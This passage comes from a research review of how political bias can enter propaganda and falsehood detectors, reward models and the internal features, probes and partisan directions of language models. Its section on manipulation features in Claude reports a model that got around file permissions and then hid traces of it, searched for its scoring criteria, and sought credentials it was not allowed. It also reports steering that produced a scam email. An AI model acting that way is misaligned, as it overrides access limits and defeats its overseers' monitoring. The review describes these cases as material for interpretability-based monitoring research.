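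In *Proppy*, Barrón-Cedeño, Da San Martino and colleagues (2019) trained a propaganda detector on outlet-level labels, using features such as word choice, writing style and readability. It scored 96.7 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed propaganda. But the test articles were labeled the same way, so the score doesn't show whether the system detected propaganda or the house style of certain outlets.

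Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, labelled techniques instead. In 451 articles, professional annotators marked 7,485 fragments that used one of the 18 techniques described earlier. With these labels, a plain sentence from a propagandistic outlet could count as harmless.

The choice of outlets still depended on Media Bias/Fact Check. The 13 outlets that it considered propagandistic supplied 372 of the 451 articles. The conservative site Freedom Outpost supplied 133 of these, and Frontpage Magazine, which belongs to the conservative David Horowitz Freedom Center, supplied 56. The 13 also include the anti-immigration site VDARE and the traditionalist Catholic paper The Remnant. None is a well-known left-wing outlet. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) describes a later version with 536 articles, whose 90 new test articles came from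 the same set of outlets. A system could therefore rank first without having to detect left-wing propaganda.

How much this matters depends on where the harmless examples come from. Suppose, as before, that a scare tactic shifts an activation by *v*, and that right-leaning content shifts it by *p* compared with left-leaning content. If a share *q*₁ of the propaganda examples and a share *q*₀ of the harmless examples lean right, the mean difference between the two classes is

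*w* = *v* + (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*p*

A probe along *w* then scores the immigrant post above the billionaire post by

*w*·*p* = *v*·*p* + (*q*₁ − *q*₀)|*p*|²

where |*p*| is the length of *p*. With outlet labels, nearly all the propaganda examples come from right-wing sites and most of the harmless ones don't, so *q*₁ − *q*₀ could be 0.8, say. With marked fragments, most of the harmless sentences come from the same right-wing sites as the propaganda, and the difference might be only 0.1. Marking fragments can therefore remove most of this tilt even though the choice of outlets is just as one-sided. Whatever tilt remains also raises the score of a calm post about immigration, so the calm posts in a matched-pair test would reveal it.

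One-sided outlets can also skew a detector through vocabulary, which this calculation leaves out. The two sides use different words in their insults and slogans, so a detector that has learned from many right-wing insults and few left-wing ones may miss the left-wing ones. The gap would then appear only in posts that use insults or slogans, and calm posts from both sides would score equally.

Outlet labels can also affect a technique detector through its inputs. Yu, Da San Martino and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles*, used Proppy's score for the whole article as one input when classifying each sentence. A harmless sentence could then score higher because the rest of the article resembles text from a propagandistic outlet. The effect was probably small here, since Proppy's score alone gave an F1 of 43.8, compared with 41.5 for flagging every sentence.

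### What annotators notice

Annotators' own politics could also bias the labels. In preliminary experiments, Da San Martino and colleagues found that ordinary annotators were unlikely to recognise even clear propaganda when they agreed with its message. This was one reason the researchers used professional annotators instead.

The professionals also often disagreed. The two members of one team scored 0.30 for agreement on which fragments to mark, and the two members of the other scored 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator missing a fragment was more common than both marking it with different labels. Each team then discussed its cases with a third person, who helped settle the final labels. Of 11,122 fragments that only one annotator had marked, 53 per cent were kept, though the share was 70 per cent for one annotator and 31 per cent for another.

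Many labels therefore depended on whether someone noticed a technique. If people notice scare tactics more easily in posts they disagree with, left-leaning annotators will mark more of the posts about immigrants and right-leaning annotators more of those about billionaires. When annotators discuss their labels, they can remove a fragment that one person marked wrongly, but they can't easily recover one that everyone missed. One remedy is to have people from both parties annotate the same texts, and to record who marked what.

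### Opinion pieces as a shortcut

A detector can also learn to recognise a genre. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, studied articles from five propaganda outlets that appeared after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and mainstream articles about the war. In earlier work on the English articles, a version of RoBERTa told the two groups apart with 99.7 per cent accuracy, and a much simpler method based on word frequencies reached 98.5 per cent.

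Faye and colleagues suspected that such scores would not carry over to new sources. The propaganda and mainstream articles covered similar topics but differed in genre. More than three quarters of the propaganda articles were opinion pieces, and the share of straight reporting was more than six times as high in the mainstream group. A classifier could do well by separating opinion from reporting. It would then wrongly flag honest opinion columns from both political sides, and it would affect one side more only if opinion made up a larger share of that side's harmless articles.

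They also trained classifiers on mainstream articles from left-leaning outlets and tested them on mainstream articles from right-leaning ones, with propaganda articles in both sets. Their main model's accuracy fell from 78.1 per cent on a random split to 69.9 per cent, and they suggest that politically varied training data is essential. These results are weak evidence for that advice, though it may be good. A text-only version had exactly the same scores as a classifier that always gives one answer, which implies that about 79 per cent of the test articles were propaganda. Always answering "propaganda" would therefore have beaten the main model on both splits. The main model's scores also imply that it flagged roughly nine in ten mainstream articles as propaganda on both splits, so it could hardly tell the two apart even on the random one.

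### Which claims get a fact-check

Detectors of falsehood often learn from fact-checkers' verdicts, so their training data depends on which claims fact-checkers choose to check. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined which politicians were mentioned in 35,014 statements checked by the American fact-checking organisations PolitiFact and Snopes between 2008 and 2023. Statements rated false had 88 per cent higher odds of mentioning mainly Democrats than statements rated true, and 26.5 per cent lower odds of mentioning mainly Republicans. This comparison counted "half true" as false.

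These large differences concern the people mentioned, not the people speaking. A false statement that names a Democrat may well be a Republican attack. Chuai and colleagues therefore measured hostility by combining the party mentioned with the share of emotional words that expressed anger, contempt or disgust. Positive scores meant hostility towards Democrats. False statements averaged 0.004 and true ones −0.005, a very small difference. PolitiFact had also checked more statements by Republican politicians (8,053) than by Democratic ones (5,640).

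Republicans may have made more false claims that were worth checking, so none of this proves that the fact-checkers were biased. Chuai and colleagues say that separating the two explanations would probably require a representative sample of all circulating misinformation.

If false statements in the training data name Democrats more often, for whatever reason, a detector may learn to treat a Democrat's name as a sign of falsehood. It would then be more likely to label a true post about Joe Biden false than a true post about Mitt Romney, even if a Democrat wrote the post about Biden.

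If fact-checkers picked only the most doubtful claims from one party and a broader range from the other, the labels would exaggerate how often the first party's claims are false, even if every verdict were correct. Checking one party more often does not by itself cause this bias.

### Training on truth

Alignment could also tilt the concept. Developers often train a reward model to score possible answers, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is better.

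Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether reward models score one political side's statements higher. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair matched on topic and similar in style and length. Three existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

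People's preferences may reflect their politics, so Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They combined three sizes of Pythia base model with four collections of facts: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, common misconceptions and obvious everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored the left-leaning statements higher. The lean usually grew with model size.

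The lean also varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall effect of political side and an adjustment for each topic. The table shows the sum of the two. Negative numbers mean higher scores for left-leaning statements. Only the signs and the order within a column are meaningful, because the two groups of reward models may score on different scales.

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on truth |
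|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |

The cause of the reward models' lean remains unexplained. Political content in the fact collections is an unlikely cause, because it made up about 2 per cent of one collection and less than 1 per cent of the others, and the researchers removed what they found. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements share superficial features, such as the word "not". A simple model that used only three-word sequences leaned the same way as the reward models on the everyday facts but not on the other three collections.

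Pretraining may partly explain the asymmetry. Pythia was trained on the Pile, where Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Training on facts may strengthen a direction for statements that the pretraining text tends to present as true, and this direction could favour the left even if the new data contains no political facts. GPT-3.5 may also have written more convincing statements for the left. Researchers could test this by having people from each party write their own side's statements.

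Falsehood detectors could also pick up political differences. A reward model trained to separate true statements from false ones is close to being such a detector, and here it also separated left from right. Many political statements express values and are neither true nor false, so greater accuracy can't fully explain the preference. These results are output scores, so they don't show whether the models' internal concepts of truth and political side overlap, and they aren't direct evidence about scare tactics.

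### Whether a left lean is inevitable

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment of minorities, aims that Hagendorff associates with the left. Many conservatives also value loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers' alignment guidelines do not explicitly include. Honesty means following the best evidence, and denial of climate change or of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. On this view, researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment.

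Hagendorff also argues that the lean comes from alignment, not from web text, but the evidence is mixed. Ceron and colleagues compared the political positions in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model, with the positions the model expressed on eight policy issues. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the aligned versions, though its answers were less consistent. The correlation between data and model was about 0.91 before alignment and 0.96 after its first stage. Alignment may still have strengthened the lean, since the data for that stage had 6.28 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. In support of Hagendorff's view, Fulay and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that base models leaned further right and moved left after fine-tuning.

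The argument about honesty works best for factual disputes. A truthful model should contradict someone who denies that the climate is warming, and it should equally contradict false claims that are popular on the left. Fulay and colleagues found that truth-trained models leaned more than three times as far left on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, as on climate change, and leaned slightly right on taxation. Hagendorff suggests that acceptance of the scientific consensus on issues like climate explains these results, but in that case the models should have leaned furthest left on climate change.

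People can interpret harmlessness differently. A conservative might think that harm to crime victims or unborn children matters most. Hagendorff acknowledges that a right-wing form of alignment could give weight to community and authority, and says that current guidelines leave these values out. If so, the left-wing lean results from what companies chose to include, and they could choose differently. Hagendorff would reply that neutrality between harmful and harmless views is not worth having. That would be a reason to want the lean, but it wouldn't show that the lean is inevitable.

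Hagendorff also cites research on average differences between left-wing and right-wing people and governments, for example in openness to new ideas, military spending and public health. Even if all of these findings are right, a model can't determine from them whether a particular post is manipulative.

Harmlessness training could still produce this asymmetry. If a model learns to treat attacks on vulnerable groups as especially harmful, and its concept of manipulation overlaps with its concept of harm, the immigrant post will score higher for manipulation than the billionaire post. The immigrant post may do more damage, which could justify treating it more strictly. But a model could rate that post as more harmful and still rate the two as equally manipulative, since both use the same scare tactic.

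## What has been found inside models that responds to propaganda, manipulation and falsehood

Before researchers can test whether training has politically biased a model's concept of manipulation, they have to find that concept in the model's activations. They have found several probes and features that might be suitable, but as of December 2026, apparently no one has published a study measuring any of them on matched left-wing and right-wing texts. The existing work mostly shows what such a study could measure and how its results could mislead.

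### The word, the accusation and the thing itself

A feature labelled "propaganda" might respond to the word or to accusations of propaganda, rather than to propaganda itself. It could be strongly active on "The museum has a room full of propaganda posters" and "That post about immigrants is pure propaganda", but inactive on the immigrant post, which contains neither the word nor an accusation but is the only one of the three texts that uses a scare tactic.

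If a feature responds to the word "propaganda" or to accusations of propaganda, a partisan difference in its activity proves little. Suppose 1,000 left-leaning posts and 1,000 right-leaning posts use scare tactics equally often, but 30 of the left-leaning posts and 15 of the right-leaning ones accuse someone of spreading propaganda. A feature for accusations will be active on twice as many left-leaning posts because left-leaning writers complained about propaganda more often, which doesn't show that the model represents the left as more propagandistic. The result could reverse if the researcher sorted posts by whose messages they discuss, because most of the left-leaning complaints would be about the right.

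A single feature can also respond both to examples of something and to discussion of it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announced a set of SAEs for the company's open Gemma 3 models, shows a feature for online scams. The feature is active on "Nigerian Prince", a phrase typical of scam emails, and on "spot a scam", which is more typical of a warning, so it might activate on both a fraudster's email and a bank's advice to its customers.

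### Propaganda features in open models

Neuronpedia, a public website, has pages on features from many open models. Most pages give a label written by a language model and list the word pieces that the feature's direction makes more likely to come next. The table shows four features whose labels mention propaganda or political manipulation.

| Model and layer | Automatic label | Word pieces made more likely | Share of word pieces on which it is active |
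|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | Phrases related to political propaganda; or the term "propaganda" and discussions of its use | "aganda", "propaganda", "posters", "leaflets" | 0.017% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | References to propaganda and influence in political contexts | "target", "Foreign" | 0.003% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | Political manipulation and the role of government; or deceptive tactics that mislead audiences | "pretending", "pretext", "disguise", "excuse" | 0.825% |
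| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Political manipulation and conspiracy theories | "RegressionTest", "attacks", "destructive" | 0.537% |

Two models labelled the GPT-2 feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo's label suggests that it detects propagandistic phrases, while GPT-4o-mini's suggests that it detects the word "propaganda". The second label is probably better, because the word piece that the feature promotes most is "aganda", the end of "propaganda", and "posters" and "leaflets" often follow that word. Neuronpedia lists a similar feature one layer earlier, and the two models' labels for it differ in the same way.

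The Llama feature's label contains the word "references", which would cover mentions and accusations of propaganda but not necessarily propaganda itself. The label also rests on few examples, because at the rate Neuronpedia gives, the feature would be active on only about 90 of the 3.1 million word pieces in the sample behind its page. Another feature, in the same model's last layer, is labelled "references to fake news and disinformation" on Neuronpedia. Donald Trump made "fake news" a standard attack on the press, so this feature might well respond to right-leaning texts that accuse journalists of lying.

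The larger Gemma feature looks more like a detector of accusations of deception. Writers mostly use "pretext" and "disguise" to describe someone else's deception, and people who are deceiving their readers tend to avoid such words. Neuronpedia's two labels for the feature would lead to different studies, because only one limits it to politics. The feature is active on about one word piece in 120, which is probably far more often than ordinary text discusses either subject, so both labels may describe only its strongest activity.

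The label of the smaller Gemma model's feature hardly matches its effects. The top word piece on Neuronpedia's list is "RegressionTest", a term from software testing. The label could still be right, because a feature in a middle layer can affect the output through later layers, which the list ignores. None of these pages breaks down a feature's activity by political side.

### How far to trust a label

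*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic labels tend to be too broad and often don't reflect that one feature can respond to several unrelated things. A labelling model given ten frightening posts about immigrants might produce the label "appeals to fear" when "alarm about immigrants" would be more accurate.

Labels based on active examples also don't show what fails to activate a feature. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it is active on a text resembling its known examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure this by collecting 15 texts that activate a feature and having GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. If seven of the new texts activate the feature, its sensitivity is 0.7. They left the automatic labels out of the instructions because,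 in early trials, including them made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which they attribute to the labels being too general.

They tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 were common enough to test and remained active when the researchers shortened the example texts. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 that were easiest to interpret by a standard automatic score, 82 (6 per cent) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2 per cent) at 0.2 or less. The selection may have favoured simple features, so the failure rate for something as abstract as propaganda could be higher.

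To check whether the low scores were due to poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 imitations that had failed to activate their target feature with real examples and unrelated texts, and asked people to judge them without knowing which was which. The judges rated 79 per cent of the failed imitations indistinguishable from the feature's other examples, compared with 83 per cent of the real ones, so the features were failing to activate on relevant texts.

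However, this test would not catch a politically one-sided feature. Suppose a feature labelled "appeals to fear" is active on nine in ten right-wing scare posts and one in ten left-wing ones. If both kinds of post are equally common, 90 per cent of its examples will be right-wing. GPT-4.1-mini will imitate that mix, and the feature's measured sensitivity will be about 0.8. On an even mix of left-wing and right-wing posts, it would be 0.5. To detect the difference, someone would have to use the label to write posts for each side and measure sensitivity on each set separately. Even if the feature proved one-sided, the model might have another that responds to left-wing scare posts.

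Larger dictionaries could make this worse, since Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as the number of features grows. A good interpretability score is also weaker evidence than it seems. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs for models with random weights, which have learned nothing, got overall scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models in at least some settings.

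A feature's label also does not reliably predict what happens when researchers steer with it. In an early Anthropic experiment, steering with features that seemed to concern gender bias could also significantly change a model's age bias. Neuronpedia labels one Gemma 2 9B feature as references to misinformation, but the feature makes the word "misinformation" less likely to come next. Perhaps it is active just after the word has appeared, when a repetition is unlikely.

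### Manipulation features in Claude

In their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues also published a list of features that might matter for safety. Claude wrote most of the feature descriptions. The list includes features for institutions misleading the public, deepfakes, racist claims about crime, and people getting close to someone with an ulterior motive.

One feature's description combines misinformation and conspiracy theories with opposition to COVID-19 vaccines and vaccine mandates. Someone can oppose a mandate on grounds of personal freedom without believing anything false, and in the United States that position is more common on the right. If the feature is as active on calm arguments against mandates as on false claims about vaccines, a detector built on it would wrongly flag many conservatives. But the description covers texts that discuss these subjects, which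 could include fact-checks, and it may group things that the feature responds to differently. The same part of the list has no entry linking misinformation to a left-wing cause. This is only weak evidence of an asymmetry, because the researchers selected the features by hand.

A model can also represent a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Concepts that appeared more often in the training text were more likely to have their own feature. A dictionary might therefore contain a feature for alarm about immigrants but none for alarm about billionaires, even if the model represents both.

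Steering, which here means strengthening a feature and seeing what the model writes, can help show whether the feature represents a thing or only the word for it. The scam-email feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on scam emails and on discussions of them. When Templeton and colleagues strengthened it, the model wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. A feature for the word "scam" alone would more likely have made the model talk about scams. The same experiment on a propaganda feature would show whether the model starts writing propaganda or describing posters and leaflets. However, steering tests only what a feature makes the model write, and a feature could produce propaganda well while detecting it unevenly.

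Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026, described a "strategic manipulation" feature. Anthropic used it, along with features for deception and other concerns, to monitor the model's conduct during training. The company recorded each feature's highest activity in every sampled transcript and flagged transcripts in the top 1 per cent, relative to a comparison set. Claude then helped group and filter the flagged transcripts for human review.

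In one flagged transcript, the "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer's files for the criteria that would determine its score. In an earlier version of the model, the feature was active while the model removed traces of a trick it had used to get around file permissions. In both cases the model itself was acting, and the feature responded to more than the word "manipulation". However, Anthropic had removed groups of transcripts before the review if a feature was active only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. That makes sense for monitoring, but a study of political asymmetry would need cases in which the model reads someone else's manipulation.

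Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied directions for deception and two other behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They report that measures of whether steering changes what the model perceives and whether it changes what the model does can disagree outright. A direction that makes a model write more deceptively might therefore be a poor guide to how it judges a political post.

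Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests how disapproval could become part of such a feature. In one task, the model had been searching for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code made it do this less, often because it refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the behaviour, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both the risky action and a negative attitude towards it. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, though the highest similarity was only 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical.

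If a manipulation feature works the same way, its activity on a post could partly reflect how much the model has learned to disapprove of the message. This is one way harmlessness training could make the feature politically asymmetric. Anthropic's experiment did not involve political texts, so this is only a hypothesis.

### Probes for persuasion

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B's activations for conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. One probe predicts whether the attempt succeeds, another classifies the persuader's strategy as a logical, emotional or credibility appeal, and a further set estimates the other person's personality. The training conversations were generated by GPT-4o, with about 100 for each class.

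The researchers tested the success probe on conversations between language models and on real ones in which people asked a partner to donate to charity. On the model-written conversations, it reached an AUC of 1 at the second-to-last turn. On the charity conversations, it did best around the middle, where most of the persuasion took place, and worse during greetings and goodbyes. In one conversation where the persuasion failed, the probe's score fell sharply when the person refused to donate but rose again at "Have a nice day!" because the probe scored friendliness as persuasion.

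Successful persuasion is also different from manipulation, since an honest argument can succeed and a scare tactic can fail. The strategy probe comes closer to measuring manipulation, because scare tactics are a kind of emotional appeal. But GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about the strategies in the charity conversations, with an agreement score of only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore judged the probe by how closely its overall mix of answers matched GPT-4's. If GPT-4 identified emotional appeals more readily on one political side, a probe with the same skew would score well.

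Jaipersaud and colleagues analysed their results by outcome, strategy and personality, not by political side. Their probes could be applied to political conversations, but the conversations would need to be carefully matched for tone. Otherwise the probes might score a polite canvasser as more persuasive than an angry one because of tone rather than content.

### Truth probes and political claims

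Researchers have studied probes for truth more than probes for propaganda, but mostly on simple facts. In an early example described in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on two models' activations for true and false statements on five topics, then tested it on a sixth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) used topics such as classes of animals, symbols of chemical elements and Spanish translations. Probes trained on single statements in Llama 3.1 8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did better with "and".

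The best truth probes rank plain statements very well, but they can still misclassify many of them once a threshold is set. In *Social Priors* (2026), a truth direction from Qwen3-32B had an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new statements in each of 15 models. But at a threshold with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the median true-positive rate was only 50 per cent.

Political claims are harder to classify as true or false because many express value judgements. A probe with only those two labels would have to misclassify "Taxes are too high", for example. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third label, "neither", which would suit many political statements. The third label would also help show whether a probe rates one side's opinions as true and the other side's as false.

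Many false political claims are plausible, unlike a statement that puts Riga in the wrong country. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined falsehoods that people in earlier eras believed. A probe that separated these from falsehoods nobody believed was almost at right angles to the truth probe, so the two measured different things. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. If so, a claim common in the training text could score as truer than an equally accurate but rarer one. The excess of left-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues found could then raise the truth scores of left-wing claims. No one appears to have tested this on matched political statements.

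A probe's accuracy can also depend on the format of the text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in chat settings. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found that the truth direction carried over to chat and only the constant offset changed. That is encouraging for comparisons of matched pairs, where the offset cancels, but a moderation system that kept the old threshold would make more mistakes in chat.

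A conversation can also change a probe's reading. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on the first turn of dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, then kept it fixed as the user continued the conversation. The probe's readings moved with the answer the model kept. The paper also cites earlier work showing that a model can represent the correct answer internally while giving a wrong one. So a chatbot might call a politician's claim false when its truth direction indicates that the claim is true.

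A probe can have a good AUC for each political side and still treat the sides asymmetrically. Suppose it scores true right-wing claims at 2 and false ones at 0, but true left-wing claims at 4.5 and false ones at 2.5. It separates true from false perfectly within each side, so both AUCs are 1. But any threshold low enough to accept the true right-wing claims also accepts the false left-wing ones. A fair comparison must therefore include the average scores of true and false claims on each side.

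The closest evidence connecting truth with politics still comes from Fulay and colleagues, who trained reward models on facts. The models leaned left, but this lean appeared in their output scores, not in a truth direction inside an ordinary chatbot.

### What a direct test would need

Some studies of politics inside models have looked for something other than propaganda. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), for instance, locates a direction for partisanship. The missing study would compare how active a representation of propaganda or manipulation is on texts from the two political sides. Since several suitable models and SAE dictionaries are public, the measurements themselves would take fairly little compute.

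Because the word "propaganda" is ambiguous, a test would need four kinds of text for each political side: a post that uses a scare tactic, a calm post on the same subject, an accusation that such a post is propaganda, and a neutral sentence that contains the word. A feature that is much more active on the accusations than on the scare posts is unsuitable, however large its partisan gap. If a feature passes this check, researchers could measure its sensitivity on each side and look for other features that respond to the texts it misses.

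A newly trained probe needs a different check, because activations have so many dimensions that a probe can fit almost any set of labels. In *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a study that includes censored Chinese models, probes for political content could reach 100 per cent accuracy, but so could probes trained on shuffled labels. Only the probes trained on the correct labels still worked on a category left out of training. A probe for scare tactics could be trained on posts about crime and taxes, then tested on posts about immigrants and billionaires. Writing and checking the matched posts would probably take the most work.

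## Whether models' representation of left and right shapes their judgements

A scare-tactic probe could score the immigrant post above the billionaire post simply because the model represents which side each post comes from. Several studies show that models represent left and right, and that changing this representation changes what they write. The evidence that it also changes how they judge someone else's text comes mainly from one experiment, in which researchers asked models about political slant, not propaganda.

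### Finding the partisan direction

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of left and right inside three small chat models. They asked each model to write a statement by each of 552 politicians, the members of the 2019–2021 Congress and the president, and gave it little more than the person's name. They recorded the output of the model's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier words, just before it began each statement. They then trained a linear probe on each head's output to predict the politician's place on a liberal–conservative scale calculated from votes in Congress.

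The best probe in each model put politicians it hadn't been trained on in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached about 0.15, and non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Much of the 0.85 probably comes from party membership. If two equally large parties don't overlap on the scale, a probe that separates them perfectly but orders each party's members at random gets 0.75.

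The models could have just memorised facts about famous politicians, so Kim and colleagues had them write in the name of 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with slant ratings from politically balanced panels. Models can also memorise an outlet's slant, but the result shows that the models represent politicians and outlets along a shared direction.

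For *The Amplifying Mirror*, the political scientist Wendy Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, posted between September 2016 and February 2023, through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained a probe at each layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones. Probes at the first few layers were not much better than chance. The AUC had passed 0.92 by layer 14 and was 0.945 at layer 18, which Tam chose for the later experiments. On tweets held out from training, the layer 18 probe had an AUC of 0.935.

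Tam also reports a Cohen's *d* of 1.94 at this layer. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, measured as a standard deviation. The average Democratic tweet scored −0.086 and the average Republican tweet 0.080, with standard deviations of 0.073 and 0.097. Dividing the difference of 0.166 by the typical spread of about 0.086 gives a *d* of about 1.9. Researchers conventionally call any *d* above 0.8 large.

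When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. Classifying the tweets by a threshold halfway between the two average scores would be right about 83 per cent of the time if the scores were normally distributed. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about party that the model's answers don't reflect.

However, the two parties tweet about different subjects, so a direction that separates their tweets may partly reflect subject, such as border security or voting rights, rather than party. It would then give the immigrant post and the billionaire post different scores even if a Democrat had written both.

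### What happens when researchers move along it

Kim and colleagues steered their three models while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated the essays' slant. Its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten Democrats, Republicans and independents. The correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. It worked in the early and middle layers but had almost no effect in the later ones.

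*The Amplifying Mirror* reports similar tests with 150 sentence openings. When pushed left, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a promise of coverage for every American. When pushed right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an apparently invented quotation to a real Republican congressman. Steering also affected answers to some questions that weren't obviously political. Asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and Des Moines, among others, when pushed right. Its advice on which car to buy did not shift politically.

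Pushing the model left or right did not always move its answers in the expected direction. It opposed repealing Obamacare in both cases. When pushed right on adding justices to the Supreme Court, it called the idea a power grab by Trump and then defended it as constitutional.

Ablation also had inconsistent effects. After it, the prompt "Bernie Sanders represents" led to a plain biographical sentence, but "Medicare for All would" still led to "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that other directions may also carry partisan information, or that later layers may rebuild what ablation removed. So if a model's verdicts remain uneven after one partisan direction is removed, political side may still be the cause.

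### What alignment changes

In a second paper, *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared this aligned model with the base model it came from. Tam gave both models 84 sentence openings about political issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. At layer 18, the base model's scores on the partisan direction ran from −0.500 to 1.253, and the aligned model's from −0.011 to 0.388.

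Their writing differed in a similar way. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative foundation's own voice, and continued a sentence about the American Civil Liberties Union with "We work to ensure". The aligned model described both organisations from the outside. The scores are harder to compare than the writing, because Tam trained the probe on the aligned model's activations. The base model may represent party along a somewhat different direction, and Tam says that finding out would require a probe trained on that model.

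Tam also trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the tweets and picked out five features with recognisable political content. None of the five was active in the aligned model on any of the 84 openings, while some were occasionally active in the base model. Strengthening a Republican feature from the five led the base model to call federal diversity programmes "a joke", and strengthening a Democratic one led it to call them a moral imperative. The aligned model described the programmes neutrally in both cases.

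Tam concludes that alignment leaves the partisan representation in place but stops it from affecting the text the model writes. The claim that it has no effect is too strong, because Tam's first paper changed the same aligned model's text by steering along the whole partisan direction. The feature experiment supports the narrower claim that strengthening either of two features was not enough to make the aligned model write partisan text.

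It is also weak evidence about moderation, for two reasons. First, the 84 openings were mostly neutral fragments, whereas Tam identified the five features from partisan tweets that activated them strongly, so the features could well be active when an aligned model reads a partisan post. Second, an open-ended prompt lets a model list arguments on both sides, but the question "Is this post propaganda?" usually requires a yes or no. Tam suggests that the forced choices in political questionnaires may produce the left lean that other studies report. Forced verdicts on posts could likewise have a lean that open-ended writing doesn't show.

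### Attacks on one side and advocacy on the other

Tam named the five features after reading the 30 tweets that activated each one most.

| Feature | Party of the top 30 tweets | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | 30 Republican | Attacks on Biden and his administration |
| 27699 | 30 Republican | Republican opposition |
| 27872 | 29 Republican | Crime and inflation |
| 19268 | 30 Democratic | Advocacy of progressive legislation |
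| 12677 | 28 Democratic | Social-justice advocacy on abortion and guns |

The Republican features mostly concern attacks and complaints, and the Democratic ones concern causes to support. Name-calling and appeals to fear are more common in attacks than in advocacy, so if the model's representation of "Republican" includes attacking, a propaganda direction may overlap with that representation. Calm Republican posts could then score higher for propaganda.

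The timing of the tweets may explain the difference, since the party out of power has more reason to attack. Trump was president for four of the years covered and Biden for only about two, so tweets spread evenly over the period should include plenty of Democratic attacks on Trump. But the Republican features concern Biden and inflation, which suggests that they come mostly from tweets posted after January 2021. If the collection contains many more tweets from those last two years, the features may reflect which party was in opposition rather than a lasting difference between the parties. Researchers could check this by training separate autoencoders on the tweets from each presidency and seeing whether the attack features from the Trump years are Democratic.

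Tam also chose the features by hand from the top of a ranking of 32,768, so there may be Democratic attack features further down. Feature 7612, which ranked in the top ten, is active on high-conflict rhetoric from both parties, and its top 30 tweets are split 16 to 14 between them. It would be a fairer starting point for a detector of aggressive rhetoric than feature 9036.

### Why a score of zero is not neutral

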